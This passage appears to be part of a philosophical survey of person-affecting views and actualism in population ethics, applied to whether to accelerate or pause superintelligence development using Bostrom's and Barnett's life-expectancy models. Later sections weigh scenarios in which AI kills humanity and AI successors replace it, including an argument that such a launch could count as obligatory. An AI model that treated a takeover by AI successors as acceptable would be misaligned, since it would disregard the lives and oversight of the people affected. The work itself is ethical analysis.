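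McMahan's other argument concerns an empty planet. If we populate it, a great many people will have good lives and a much smaller number will have bad ones. Roberts assigns these lives values of 10 and −10. If the good lives don't count, we have only the bad ones to weigh, and it seems we must leave the planet empty. The survival of humanity on Earth raises the same problem, because any long future will include some miserable people. McMahan warns that unless good lives can offset bad ones, the balance of reasons may favour extinction.

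Roberts agrees that we may populate the planet. Her reason is that each possible settler, considered separately, has a high chance of a good life and a low chance of a bad one, not that some people's happiness compensates for other people's misery. She compares this to a gamble on behalf of your own child, who will have a lifetime well-being of zero if you do nothing. You could take a step that would very probably improve the child's life greatly but might make it worse than no life at all. Roberts thinks you may take that step, and that taking it was permissible even if it turns out badly.

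Her solution depends on our not knowing who will be unlucky. Suppose that some of the frozen embryos on the ship carry a gene that guarantees a life of agony, and that we know which ones but can't remove them without destroying the whole cargo. The same people would live the same lives as in the original case, but some of them would have no prospect of a good life, so we could no longer say the voyage is a good gamble for everyone.

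Roberts also accepts that the outcome with the miserable settlers, though permissible to choose, is worse than the outcome with an empty planet. If existing people fare equally well either way, the same principle ranks nearly every realistic human future below a painless extinction, because one miserable person is enough to make a future worse. On this view, we may work for humanity's survival, but we should expect success to make the world worse.

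McMahan isn't entirely comfortable with his own position either. He ends with a dilemma, which Roberts quotes. If our reason to create a well-off person is weak, our reason to avoid extinction is also weaker than many of us believe. If the first reason is strong, we have a duty to have children far more often than most people accept. Someone who thinks the reason is weak could reply that it might apply to each of a hundred quadrillion people, whose well-being would add up to a great deal even if it counted for only a thousandth as much as ours. But Roberts objects that on views like this, we might have to make everyone alive drastically worse off for a tiny chance that humanity survives forever.

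### What contractualists owe to people who never exist

On T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Individuals can object to a principle only on their own behalf, so a large sum of well-being is not in itself an objection. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek 2019) examines how Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies this theory to extinction. She thinks causing extinction would be wrong because of what it would do to people who already exist, such as killing them early, but the pill has no such effects.

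Finneron-Burns excludes merely possible people because, if we follow a principle that lets us leave someone uncreated, and do leave her uncreated, nobody exists to bear a burden as a result. Although she sometimes sounds like an actualist, as when she writes that we can wrong only people who did, do or will "actually exist", her argument depends on who would exist if people followed the principle, whatever they in fact do. Read that way, it permits the pill unconditionally, as weak actualism does.

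One response treats non-existence as equal in value to a neutral life, so that anyone we fail to create bears a burden after all. Beard and Kaczmarek reject this response because it threatens to paralyse contractualism. Almost everything we do affects who is born, so almost every principle would face an objection from somebody it prevented from existing.

Beard and Kaczmarek prefer an idea from a paper by Derek Parfit, published after his death in 2017. Parfit held that existing can be good for a person without being better for her than not existing. On his Wide Person-Affecting Principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, even if the two outcomes contain different people. If we take the pill, we impose no burden on later people, but we withhold a benefit from them. Beard and Kaczmarek see no reason why contractualists should recognise burdens, but not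 withheld benefits, as grounds for rejecting a principle.

Finneron-Burns also argues, drawing on Rivka Weinberg, that existence is a precondition for having interests and is not itself an interest. Beard and Kaczmarek point out that somebody whose life is terrible can surely complain of having been created. What matters to her is the kind of life she has, and the same could be true of a person with a good life.

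But if everyone takes the pill, it is hard to say who has the objection. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that we ignore the interests of the person who, in the other outcome, exists and is glad to exist. On Roberts's thesis, this kind of loss does not count, so her dispute with McMahan arises again in contractualist terms. Beard and Kaczmarek claim only that contractualists are free to recognise such objections.

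They add that claims to be created may carry less weight than the claims of existing people. This helps with paralysis, but it leads back to McMahan's dilemma. Contractualists usually compare objections one person at a time. In Glover's case, an existing person loses 2 by refusing the pill, and taking it withholds 10 from a later person. Taking the pill is therefore wrong unless we discount the later person's claim at least fivefold. But the same comparison applies to a couple who would each lose 2 by having a child whose life would be worth 10. A discount large enough to permit the couple to remain childless would also permit the last generation to take the pill. A contractualist who doesn't add up claims can't reply that extinction affects more people.

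### Conditional reasons and the value of humanity

Johann Frick distinguishes reasons to create happy people from reasons to keep humanity going, and holds that we have only the second kind.

His argument for the negative answer began in a dissertation, *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* (Frick 2014), which treats our reasons to give people good lives as conditional on their existence. Frick blames the difficulty of explaining the procreation asymmetry on the assumption that well-being is something to promote, so that more of it is always better. He compares procreation to promising. If you make a promise, you have a reason to keep it, but you have no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. In the same way, we have a reason to ensure that if a person exists, her life is worth living. We comply with this reason equally well by creating a happy person or by creating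 nobody, and fail to comply only if we create somebody miserable.

This explains the asymmetry without mentioning what we will actually do, so whether taking the pill is permissible does not depend on whether we take it. In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, Frick (2020) presents the theory as a middle way between narrow person-affecting views and total utilitarianism, and intends it to give the usual verdicts on non-identity cases too.

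Aaron (2022) disputes the analogy, arguing that cases like promising don't provide the parallel Frick needs. He also argues that even if beneficence means acting for people's sake, it doesn't follow that we have no reason to create happy people. The forum post *Against Conditional Beneficence* accuses Frick of equivocating about what it means for a reason to concern states of affairs rather than the people in them. In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Bykvist and Campbell (2025) consider his account more plausible than earlier ones but criticise how it explains the asymmetry.

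Beard and Kaczmarek attack one of Frick's supporting arguments. Following Broome, Frick observes that when we decide whether to make a road safer, we count the people whose lives we would save but not the descendants they would have. He takes this as a sign that we are neutral about creating happy people. But we also ignore the few descendants who would be miserable, even though, on Frick's view, their lives ought to count against making the road safer. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that we leave descendants out because we have little idea how their lives would go.

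Frick argues in *On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) that we have reason to keep humanity going because humanity itself has final value, meaning value for its own sake, as natural wonders and great works of art do. He thinks the right response to such value is to preserve what has it, not to produce as many happy lives as possible. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, treats this as one of the main alternatives to the view that extinction is terrible because it prevents so many flourishing lives.

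Frick's proposal weakens McMahan's inference from the pill. McMahan reasoned that if the pill makes things worse even though existing people gain from it, it must do so because of the people who never exist. But it might instead make things worse because humanity would end. We can compare the two explanations by imagining a different pill, which would shrink every later generation to ten thousand people and leave them just as happy. This pill would prevent almost as many good lives as Glover's, so it should be almost as bad on McMahan's explanation, but much less bad on Frick's, because humanity would survive. Anyone who finds the end of humanity far more disturbing than the smaller population has some reason to think Frick is closer to the truth.

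Actualists can also accept Frick's reason. Humanity already exists, so its value counts whether or not anyone is born later, and the objection to extinction remains even if we choose extinction. This makes more concrete the reply that an actualist could appeal to something other than people's interests. But it doesn't settle how much humanity's value weighs against gains to existing people, and there is no obvious reason why that value should grow with the number of later lives.

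It is also unclear what would count as preserving humanity, a question that, according to *‘Humanity’*, Frick leaves open at the end of his paper. *‘Humanity’* suggests that most people think of humanity as something like a corporate body, independent of its members, rather than as all the humans alive at a given time. If so, the species might outlive humanity, for example if its last few members lost their language and culture. Humanity might also survive the extinction of the species if some successor carried on enough of what we value.

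### Reasons that permit without requiring

Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, offers a person-affecting view about which acts are right or wrong, rather than which outcomes are better. He rejects total utilitarianism partly because it could require us to let everyone alive suffer enormous harms so that the far future contained 10⁴⁰ happy people instead of 10²⁰.

His theory distinguishes requiring reasons, which can make an act obligatory, from permitting reasons, which can only help to make it permissible. Suppose you could save a stranger from a boulder by sacrificing your legs. The stranger's life gives you a requiring reason to do it. The loss of your legs gives you a permitting reason not to, which is strong enough to make either choice permissible.

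Pummer applies this to Amy, who would have sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering. Her suffering gives us a requiring reason not to create her, because she could complain of it if she existed. Her happiness gives us no requiring reason to create her, because nobody could complain if we didn't, but it does give us a permitting reason, because she would have something to say in favour of being created. We may therefore have happy children even though every life contains some suffering, but their happiness never requires us to have them.

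On this theory, every requiring reason in Glover's pill case favours taking the pill. Existing people would gain 2 each, and nobody would be born to suffer. The later people's happiness could still make it permissible to refuse. So we may take the pill, and perhaps we may also refuse it, whichever we actually do.

Pummer insists that there are moral reasons to avoid extinction, and denies only that the happiness of possible future people is a source of them. But on his stated view, all reasons for acting come from the points of view of particular individuals, which rules out a reason like Frick's. The reasons to avoid extinction must then come from the people it would hurt, so they count strongly against most ways of going extinct, but not against the pill.

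Pummer does count future people's suffering when our choice affects who will exist. We can be obligated to create lives with less suffering instead of different, happy lives with more suffering. His view could therefore forbid us to leave our descendants a dangerous and unpleasant world when we could have had different descendants in a better one, while permitting us to have no descendants at all.

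### People who split in two

Thornley argues that person-affecting views have fewer advantages than they seem to, using an example in which a person divides. Suppose we could split Anna's brain and put each half into an exact copy of her body. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would both inherit her memories, character and stream of consciousness. If we don't split her, she has a life worth 80. If we do, she has 70 before the split, and Lefty and Righty have 100 each afterwards.

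Defenders of a person-affecting view have to decide whether Lefty and Righty are extra people, whose happiness gives us no reason to act. If they are, then only Anna's happiness counts, and the view either forbids the split or at least permits us not to perform it. But the split seems good for Anna. If only Lefty had survived the operation, Anna would in effect have enjoyed another 100, and it is hard to see how Righty's survival could make this bad for her. So a view meant to reflect concern for how people fare would not require us to do what seems best for the only person whose happiness it counts.

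We might count half of Lefty's and half of Righty's welfare. Thornley's reply uses three outcomes:

| | Anna | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 80 | Never exists | Never exists |
| Unequal split | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Equal split | 10 | 60 | 60 |

By the same reasoning as before, the unequal split is better for Anna than no split. The equal split seems better for her than the unequal one, since Lefty loses 30 and Righty gains 50. So the equal split is better for her than no split. But if we halve the welfare of Lefty and Righty, the equal split is worth only 70, and on this view it is better to leave her whole, at 80.

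The remaining option is to count Lefty and Righty fully. Thornley then asks us to imagine that humans split every seventy years, somewhat like amoebae. Everyone in the far future would then be a continuation of someone alive today, so a person-affecting view would have to count them all. If it added up their welfare and used expected values, it would require us to make our own lives barely worth living for a tiny increase in the chance of a long future. Thornley puts the required increase at eight in ten million, but his figures of eight billion people today and a hundred quadrillion future lives give eight in a hundred million.

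Many people adopt person-affecting views because they don't want to make huge sacrifices for a remote chance of a large future. Thornley concludes that we are bothered by the size of the sacrifice and the poor odds, not by the fact that the beneficiaries may never exist. A defender can reply that the amoeba people would be making the sacrifice for themselves. Thornley finds little comfort in that and says he has run out of arguments on this point.

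The argument does less damage to someone who holds the view for other reasons. Quine doubted that there were any merely possible people, and the amoeba example doesn't address that doubt. The argument also doesn't show that taking the pill is wrong. Thornley has a more direct case for that, which he credits to a referee. Everyone alive will have a wonderful life, but there will be no future generations unless you endure the small pain of scratching your finger. Person-affecting views that forbid making existing people any worse off for the sake of extra happy lives forbid you to scratch it, and less strict views let you refuse. Thornley notes that strong actualism is an exception, because it requires you to scratch your finger if you do scratch it. It also requires you not to scratch it if you don't.

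### An argument from four outcomes

Andreas Mogensen posted a shorter argument in March 2025, during the online discussion *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett 2025). He thinks he owes it to Teruji Thomas, who may have got it from Tomi Francis. It targets the claim that adding a happy person never makes an outcome better. There are four possible people and four outcomes:

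| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | Never exists | Never exists |
| B | 5 | Never exists | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | Never exists |
| D | 5 | −2 | 6 | Never exists |

B seems clearly better than A, because it replaces a miserable person with two happy ones. But Mogensen argues that believers in neutrality can't say so:

1. B and C are equally good, since they contain the same number of people at the same levels.
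2. C and D contain the same people and have the same total, 9, so D is at least as good as C.
3. So D is at least as good as B.
4. If B were better than A, D would be better than A too.
5. But D only adds a happy person to A, so by neutrality it isn't better than A.
6. So B isn't better than A.

Mogensen mistakenly wrote that D has a higher total than C. The totals are equal, but that is enough for the argument. Someone who cares about the worst off might still prefer C to D, because D leaves Person 2 at −2. We can deal with this by raising Person 3 from 6 to 60 in D. Neutrality still implies that D is no better than A, since under neutrality it doesn't matter how happy the additional person is.

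Lukas Gloor replied in the discussion that D is better than C only if the people in them already exist. He thinks someone planning the population of an empty planet could defensibly choose either, because possible people have no settled interests to consult. He added that the ranking could change if creating nobody were also an option. Michael St Jules was also willing to let the ranking of outcomes depend on which others are available. He took the example as evidence that "the good" may not exist independently of a particular point of view.

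McDermott's Harm Minimization illustrates this reply. It adds up how far existing people fall short of their best available lives. If only A and B are available, A harms Person 2 by 2 and B harms nobody, so B is better. If all four outcomes are available, Person 2 could have had 2 and Person 3 could have had 6. Every outcome then contains a total harm of 4, so B is no better than A.

Mogensen objects that outcomes don't have to be options. We can ask whether the world would be better if an extra happy person came to exist without anyone choosing it. If so, it's hard to see why it wouldn't also be better when somebody brings that person into existence. St Jules would deny that it would be better in either case, and would compare natural outcomes by the same rules as chosen ones. That is consistent, but we then need to know which of the countless possible outcomes to include in the comparison.

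Actualism avoids the argument in a different way. Suppose we add up the welfare of actual people only. If A is actual, only Persons 1 and 2 count, so B is worth 5 and C is worth 7. They aren't equally good, and the argument fails at its first step. If D is actual, Person 3 counts, so D is better than A by 9 to 3 and neutrality is false. B is better than A whichever outcome is actual, by 5 to 3, 9 to 5 or 7 to 3. So an actualist can accept the obvious judgement that B is better than A, whether or not C and D are available. The drawback is that the ranking of the other outcomes depends on which outcome is actual.

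The argument is most a problem for Roberts, who ranks outcomes and treats extinction as no worse than survival when other things are equal. Her restriction on neutrality already makes the comparison depend on which other outcomes are available, so she could respond much as St Jules does. The argument doesn't apply to Pummer's theory, which is only about what we may do. Mogensen himself finds such theories much more plausible than the claim that additional happy lives make an outcome no better.

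The table shows what each view implies about a painless extinction when existing people gain nothing from it, and when they gain 2 each, as in Glover's case. In both cases, all later people would be happy, and no available option would have made them happier.

| View | Existing people gain nothing | Existing people gain 2 each | Does the verdict depend on what we choose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Wrong | Wrong if enough later people would be born | No |
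| McMahan | Worse than survival | Worse than survival | No |
| Roberts | Neither better nor worse than survival | Better than survival | No |
| Finneron-Burns | Permissible | Permissible | No, if we ask who would exist under each principle |
| Contractualism as Beard and Kaczmarek extend it | Later people's claims count against it | Depends on the weight of those claims | No |
| Frick | Humanity's value counts against it | Depends on the weight of humanity's value | No |
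| Pummer | Permissible | Permissible | No |
| Weak actualism | Permissible | Permissible | No |
| Strong and stable actualism | Permissible if chosen, otherwise wrong | Obligatory if chosen, otherwise wrong | Yes |

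## What actualism implies for accelerating or pausing AI

A painless extinction harms nobody who is alive, but an AI catastrophe would probably kill everyone. An argument for building advanced AI quickly therefore has to show that people alive today stand to gain enough to justify the danger to them, as well as that later generations who never exist would have no complaint. Writers who favour speed have tried to show that the gains are large enough, but without appealing to actualism. No philosopher seems to have applied actualism by name to the question of how fast to develop AI.

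### Life expectancy with and without superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the most detailed case, counting only people who exist now. Although he is known for arguing that preventing extinction matters because so many people could live in the future, he leaves that "impersonal" perspective for future work.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. It assumes a life expectancy of 40 years without superintelligence and about 1,400 years for people who survive the launch. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%.

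In the general version, m₀ is the annual death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, while q₀ and q₁ measure the quality of life before and after. Launching increases people's expected years of life, adjusted for quality, if and only if:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives and left their quality unchanged, the limit would fall to 33%.

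The 97% figure comes from valuing a year of life in the thirtieth century as much as next year. Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future. With a discount rate of 3% a year, which he treats as medium, his formulas give about 44% as the highest acceptable risk for launching now instead of never. He also allows for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying.

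Most of the paper concerns when to launch. In the basic timing model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year, while people keep dying of other causes. Existing people do best if we launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), where r is the continuous rate at which it falls. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, it reaches that level, about 19%, after roughly nine years. If it falls by only a hundredth each year, waiting reduces the risk so little that existing people do best if we launch immediately, at 50%.

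Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. Longer delays make sense when the risk starts very high and safety research makes steady but slow progress. He also expects research to speed up once researchers can study a system that is ready to deploy. He therefore favours moving quickly to that stage and then pausing for months or a few years, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the running example, this is Accelerate followed by a short Pause.

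He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. For example, a badly designed pause could become permanent or push development into military or secret programmes.

### Acceleration when the risk is low

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, also relies on benefits to people alive today, but he doesn't deny that later people have moral claims. He thinks we can't predict how AI policy will affect the world over millions of years, so we should judge it by the effects we can foresee, as we do with housing or medicine. He believes that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would hardly reduce the risk. In his view, technologies such as aeroplanes and anaesthesia became safer mainly because people used them widely and fixed the problems that arose.

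He would accept a one-year delay to reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to reduce it by one point. He estimates that during those ten years, nearly a billion people would die of diseases and ageing that AI might have cured.

We can check these judgements with Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day from all causes. At that rate, a year's delay would lead to at most 62 million deaths, and a decade's delay to 620 million. A one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of killing eight billion people would save 80 million lives on average. If only existing people count, a year's delay is worthwhile when it reduces the risk by about 0.8 percentage points or more, which fits both of Barnett's judgements. But this assumes that AI would prevent every death from the day of its launch. New treatments need trials and factories, so a delay would lead to fewer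 deaths than calculated here.

A commenter on Barnett's post suggested speeding up work on specialised scientific tools, such as the protein-modelling system AlphaFold, while slowing down general-purpose AI. Barnett replied that better medical AI alone would probably not reverse ageing, because new treatments also depend on industries to develop, manufacture and deliver them. He thinks general-purpose agents would help most with that broader work, and that their usefulness is what makes them risky.

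The case for a gamble weakens if Barnett is wrong and safer tools could extend life substantially. If those tools could raise life expectancy to 200 years without any risk of extinction, launching superintelligence would be better for existing people only if its risk were below 86%. If they could raise it to 1,000 years, the limit would be 29%. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing could justify waiting decades, but he doesn't estimate how likely one is, as critics complained in the online discussion of his paper.

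### What changes when later people count

Bostrom's restriction to existing people is presentism. It differs most clearly from actualism if we plan to launch in ten years. By then, more than a billion children will have been born, and the launch could kill them. A presentist deciding today ignores these children, just as she ignores Ben, whereas an actualist counts them.

If we launch immediately, the difference concerns people born afterwards. Suppose that the same later people would be born whether we launched successfully or never launched, and that they would live equally well either way. Let F be the number of years they would live in total, divided by the number of people alive today. Launching then gives everyone together (1 − x) × (1,400 + F) years for each existing person, and never launching gives 40 + F. If we count all these people, launching is better only when:

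x < 1,360 / (1,400 + F)

When F is 0, the limit is Bostrom's 97%. When F is 1,400, so that later people have as many years in total as existing people would have after a successful launch, the limit is 49%. When F is 140,000, it is about 1%. Thornley's figure of a hundred quadrillion future lives of 70 years each makes F 875 million and the limit less than two in a million.

For an actualist, which of these figures applies depends on how the launch turns out. If we launch and everyone dies, the later people never exist, so the limit is 97% however large F is. If the launch succeeds, they do exist, and the limit is lower. As with the earlier gambles, an actualist who judges by expected value has to know the outcome of the launch before deciding whether it was right.

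The result changes again if, as is likely, different people would be born depending on whether we launched. The lives of people born after a successful launch then count only in its favour, and we compare (1 − x) × (1,400 + F) with 40. The table shows the highest risk at which launching is right:

| F | Everyone dies | Launch succeeds, same later people either way | Launch succeeds, different later people |
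|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 49% | 98.6% |
| 140,000 | 97% | 1% | 99.97% |

A larger future lowers the limit in the third column and raises it in the fourth. Strong actualism can be more permissive than Bostrom's presentism, the view behind the 97% figure. If a cabinet launched AI at a 98% risk of extinction and humanity survived, strong actualism would imply that the launch had been obligatory. On Bostrom's presentism it would have been wrong, because existing people could expect only 28 more years of life with the launch, compared with 40 without it.

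Choosing never to launch can also make that choice right, as choosing Pause did in the earlier examples. If F is 1,400 and the later people are different, it does so at any level of risk.

These figures treat a world without superintelligence as safe, which Bostrom denies. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of going extinct from other causes, and a successful launch would remove this danger. With F at 140,000 and the same later people either way, the limit rises from 1% to about 11%. So even someone who gives later people full weight could accept a sizeable risk from AI if it replaced a similar risk from something else.

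Counting later people also affects how long we should wait. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, launching after about nine years is best for existing people. Now suppose we also count later people, and that the same ones would be born whenever we launched and would lose nothing if we waited. With F at 1,400, the best time to launch is after about 17 years, when the risk has fallen to 8%. With F at 140,000, the best time is after about 67 years, when four-fifths of the people alive today would be dead.

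Suppose we wait 17 years, launch, and everyone dies. If we leave aside children born during the wait, only people alive today count, and their interests favoured launching after nine years. An actualist who judges by expected value would then have to draw the strange conclusion that, because everyone died, we should have launched earlier, when a catastrophe was more than twice as likely.

Barnett's belief that the risk is low makes it harder for an actualist to ignore later people. If the risk is 2%, there is a 98% chance that later people will be actual. If, as before, the same people would be born either way and F is more than about seven times 1,400, counting them in full would make even a decade's delay worthwhile to reduce the risk by one percentage point. Barnett could reply that we still can't predict how our choices will affect later people. That is a good reason not to guess what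 their politics will be like, but it is a weaker reason to ignore extinction, because we can predict that no one will be born after humanity dies out.

### The claims of the people a catastrophe would kill

Anyone who dies in an AI catastrophe is actual, and so still has a claim against whoever caused it. If we judge the launch by its results, it was wrong, because existing people got nothing from it and would otherwise have had 40 years each. Accelerate is therefore much harder to defend in practice than in the childless version of the example.

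Bostrom doesn't deny these claims. He argues that the same people have a great deal to gain, so the argument depends on how large the gain is and who receives it. If survivors could expect 1,400 more years of life, age would make little difference. Launching superintelligence would raise the life expectancy of someone with 10 years left if the risk were below 99%, and of someone with 70 years left if it were below 95%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each person's life, those limits would fall to 67% and 22%. At a risk of 40%, launching would then raise the older person's life expectancy and lower the younger person's.

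Bostrom recognises this conflict. He thinks giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and can't wait as long. He also considers the view that living well beyond seventy adds little to a person's life. That view would favour a later launch, but he rejects it because the usual burdens of old age might disappear.

### AI successors as actual beings

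Barnett points out that an AI catastrophe would differ from an asteroid impact because the systems that destroyed humanity would presumably survive and might build a civilisation of their own. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", which he regards as a disaster for the eight billion people it would kill, but not as the loss of everything that intelligent life might have achieved.

If these successors had interests, an actualist would have to count them, because they would also be actual. Suppose their lives would be worth S years of good human life for each person alive today. After the catastrophe, existing people have 0 years and the successors have S. If we had never launched, existing people would have had 40 and the successors would not have existed. Strong actualism with totals therefore implies that launching was right, judged by its results, if S is more than 40. Without successors,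 it implies that launching was wrong, because existing people have 0 years instead of 40.

A total utilitarian also counts the successors, but compares S with 40 + F, which includes the human generations that the catastrophe prevented. If S is 1,000 and F is 140,000, the total utilitarian concludes that launching was a terrible mistake. The actualist concludes that it was obligatory, because the AI successors count once they exist, while the prevented human generations are left out.

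An actualist could avoid this verdict by holding that people have a right not to be killed, however much their killers' creations would benefit. That seems right, but it appeals to something other than a comparison of interests. An actualist could also reject Comparability and deny that the successors are better off for existing. But then a pause wouldn't be better for later humans either.

The successors might also lack consciousness and so have no interests, in which case they add nothing to the calculation. Or their lives might be miserable, which would strengthen the case against launching, but only if we launch. Barnett thinks it is confused to assume that only biological brains can produce moral value. Bostrom's paper sets aside digital minds with moral status, along with other "arcane" questions. An actualist assessing an AI takeover can't set aside whether the successors have moral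 status, since the answer determines who counts afterwards.

### Many companies and states

In the cabinet examples, one agent chooses between Accelerate and Pause, but Bostrom acknowledges that nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes the race to build it as a collective action problem that only coordination among all the relevant companies and governments could solve. It reports that Elon Musk takes part because he believes the race would happen even without him.

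Under actualism, an agent's choice can justify itself only if it affects who will exist. Suppose that two companies are each deciding whether to build a system that would certainly cause extinction. If the second company will build it anyway, later people will never exist whatever the first does. The first company can then say that its choice prevented nobody's birth, but this excuse depends on the second company's behaviour rather than on actualism, since a total utilitarian who looked only at the effects of the choice would agree. If the second company will hold back, the first decides whether later people exist, and its choice is like the cabinet's.

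We can also consider the two companies as a group. If both build the system, they could have prevented extinction only by pausing together. Strong actualism can permit what they did as a group, provided existing people gained more from it than they would have from a joint pause.

Under actualism, whether one company's gamble with extinction was permissible may depend on a disaster that another company causes. Suppose ten companies each launch a system with a 1% chance of killing everyone, and the third company's system does so. Later people never exist, so their claims don't count against any of the ten, including the first company, whose system did no harm. If all ten systems had been safe and those later people had been born, their claims could have made the first company's gamble wrong. A regulator would want to hold the first company to the same standard in both cases.

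### Consent, killing and descendants

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom considers only people alive today and largely ignores what they want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He says that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree first.

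The objection about consent is strong because Bostrom himself compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. A surgeon who thinks an operation would raise a patient's life expectancy still needs the patient's permission. In the online discussion, Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that we can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it also means that the calculation can't establish whether a company or a government may impose the operation on everyone else.

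Another objection builds on a footnote in which Bostrom notes that his risk figure could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One commenter imagined killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be 42 years, the same as with a 97% risk of killing everyone, and slightly better than 40. Most people would find the killing horrifying. The commenter argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse still, because the 3% who survive the killing could have descendants.

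Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, even if the numbers are the same. The killing would also leave some people with far more than others, which matters to people who value equal outcomes as well as equal chances. These replies explain why the killing might be worse in some respects, but they don't address the commenter's point about descendants.

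The economics paper *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that people who aren't purely selfish can partly protect themselves against their own deaths by having children, but not against human extinction. Strong actualism captures this difference only when the gamble succeeds. If the gamble fails and everyone dies, no descendants count. An actualist who judges by expected value then compares 42 with 40, as a presentist does for both the gamble and the killing.

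Someone who counts only existing people can still care about descendants indirectly, because many existing people want their children and grandchildren to live, or want humanity to continue. Bostrom thinks the effects of concern for living relatives roughly cancel out, since the old and the young care about each other. But this argument doesn't cover people who want there to be later generations. In the discussion, he said that a preference for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise extinction risk.

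Even a modest concern for future generations could delay the best launch date considerably. Another commenter supposed that existing people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, they could then wait almost 20 years instead of nine, which would cut the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. An actualist can accept this reason for waiting even if the launch then kills everyone, because the people who wanted humanity to continue were actual, but the reason would disappear if they stopped caring.

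A further objection is that the same reasoning would have encouraged every earlier generation to gamble humanity's future on a small chance of immortality. Actualism handles this objection better than presentism does. Because we exist, an actualist can count our lives as a reason against our ancestors taking that gamble, while a presentist judging from our ancestors' point of view can't. But if our ancestors had gambled and lost, we would never have existed, so an actualist would have had to leave us out too.

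Bostrom generally answered his critics by saying that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, or be represented in a "moral parliament", in which delegates for several moral theories bargain over what to do. He also thinks governments act more as if they cared about their existing citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Häggström had anticipated this kind of answer, and thinks it would let Bostrom distance himself from reckless conclusions that policymakers may still take literally.

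Philosophers often work out what a single moral view implies, but those implications may change when we combine the view with others. Suppose F is 140,000, and we give each year of a later person's life a hundredth of the weight of an existing person's year, whether or not the later person will be actual. The highest acceptable risk for launching now instead of never then falls from 97% to 49%. If we give later people's years a tenth of the weight, it falls to about 9%. Someone who thinks the person-affecting view is mostly right could therefore still reject most of the gambles it allows.

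### Helping the people who will exist

Michael St Jules draws a different practical conclusion from person-affecting ideas. In the 2025 online symposium where Mogensen presented his argument from four outcomes, St Jules said he sees no reason to create people for their own sake, but if future people are going to exist, he wants their lives to go well. Reducing extinction risk would save billions of existing people, but humanity might have an astronomical number of descendants if it survives. It therefore seems better to him to focus on improving our descendants' lives, assuming we survive, than on making sure we have any.

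Suppose one programme would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and another would make later people's lives 1% better if humanity survives. Suppose also that existing people expect 1,400 years each, F is 140,000, and survival is already very likely. On the total view, each programme is worth about 1,400 years per existing person. If we count existing people's survival but give no weight to bringing later people into existence, the first programme is worth 14 years per existing person, while the second is still worth about 1,400.

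Another participant objected that almost anything we do changes who will be born, so we can't make particular future people better off. St Jules agreed that on a strict person-affecting view we probably wouldn't benefit them much, if at all. He pointed out that wider views, such as the one Thomas describes, can rank a future with happier people above one with different, less happy people without implying that we must create anyone. Strong actualism doesn't support his priority so easily. If we neglected the second programme and different people were born as a result, they would exist only because of our neglect and have no complaint about it.

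St Jules's approach doesn't automatically favour either Accelerate or Pause. A faster route to AI might lead to a future in which vast numbers of beings suffer, and a pause could then be valuable even if it didn't reduce the risk of extinction. One participant argued that a global moratorium would both protect existing people and reduce the risk of enormous suffering. St Jules was not convinced that this was the best way to prevent suffering. He worried that a pause would give more groups time to prepare to build advanced AI, which could make conflict between them more likely once the pause ended. The participant replied that a proper moratorium would make research on such systems taboo worldwide, so very few people would do it.
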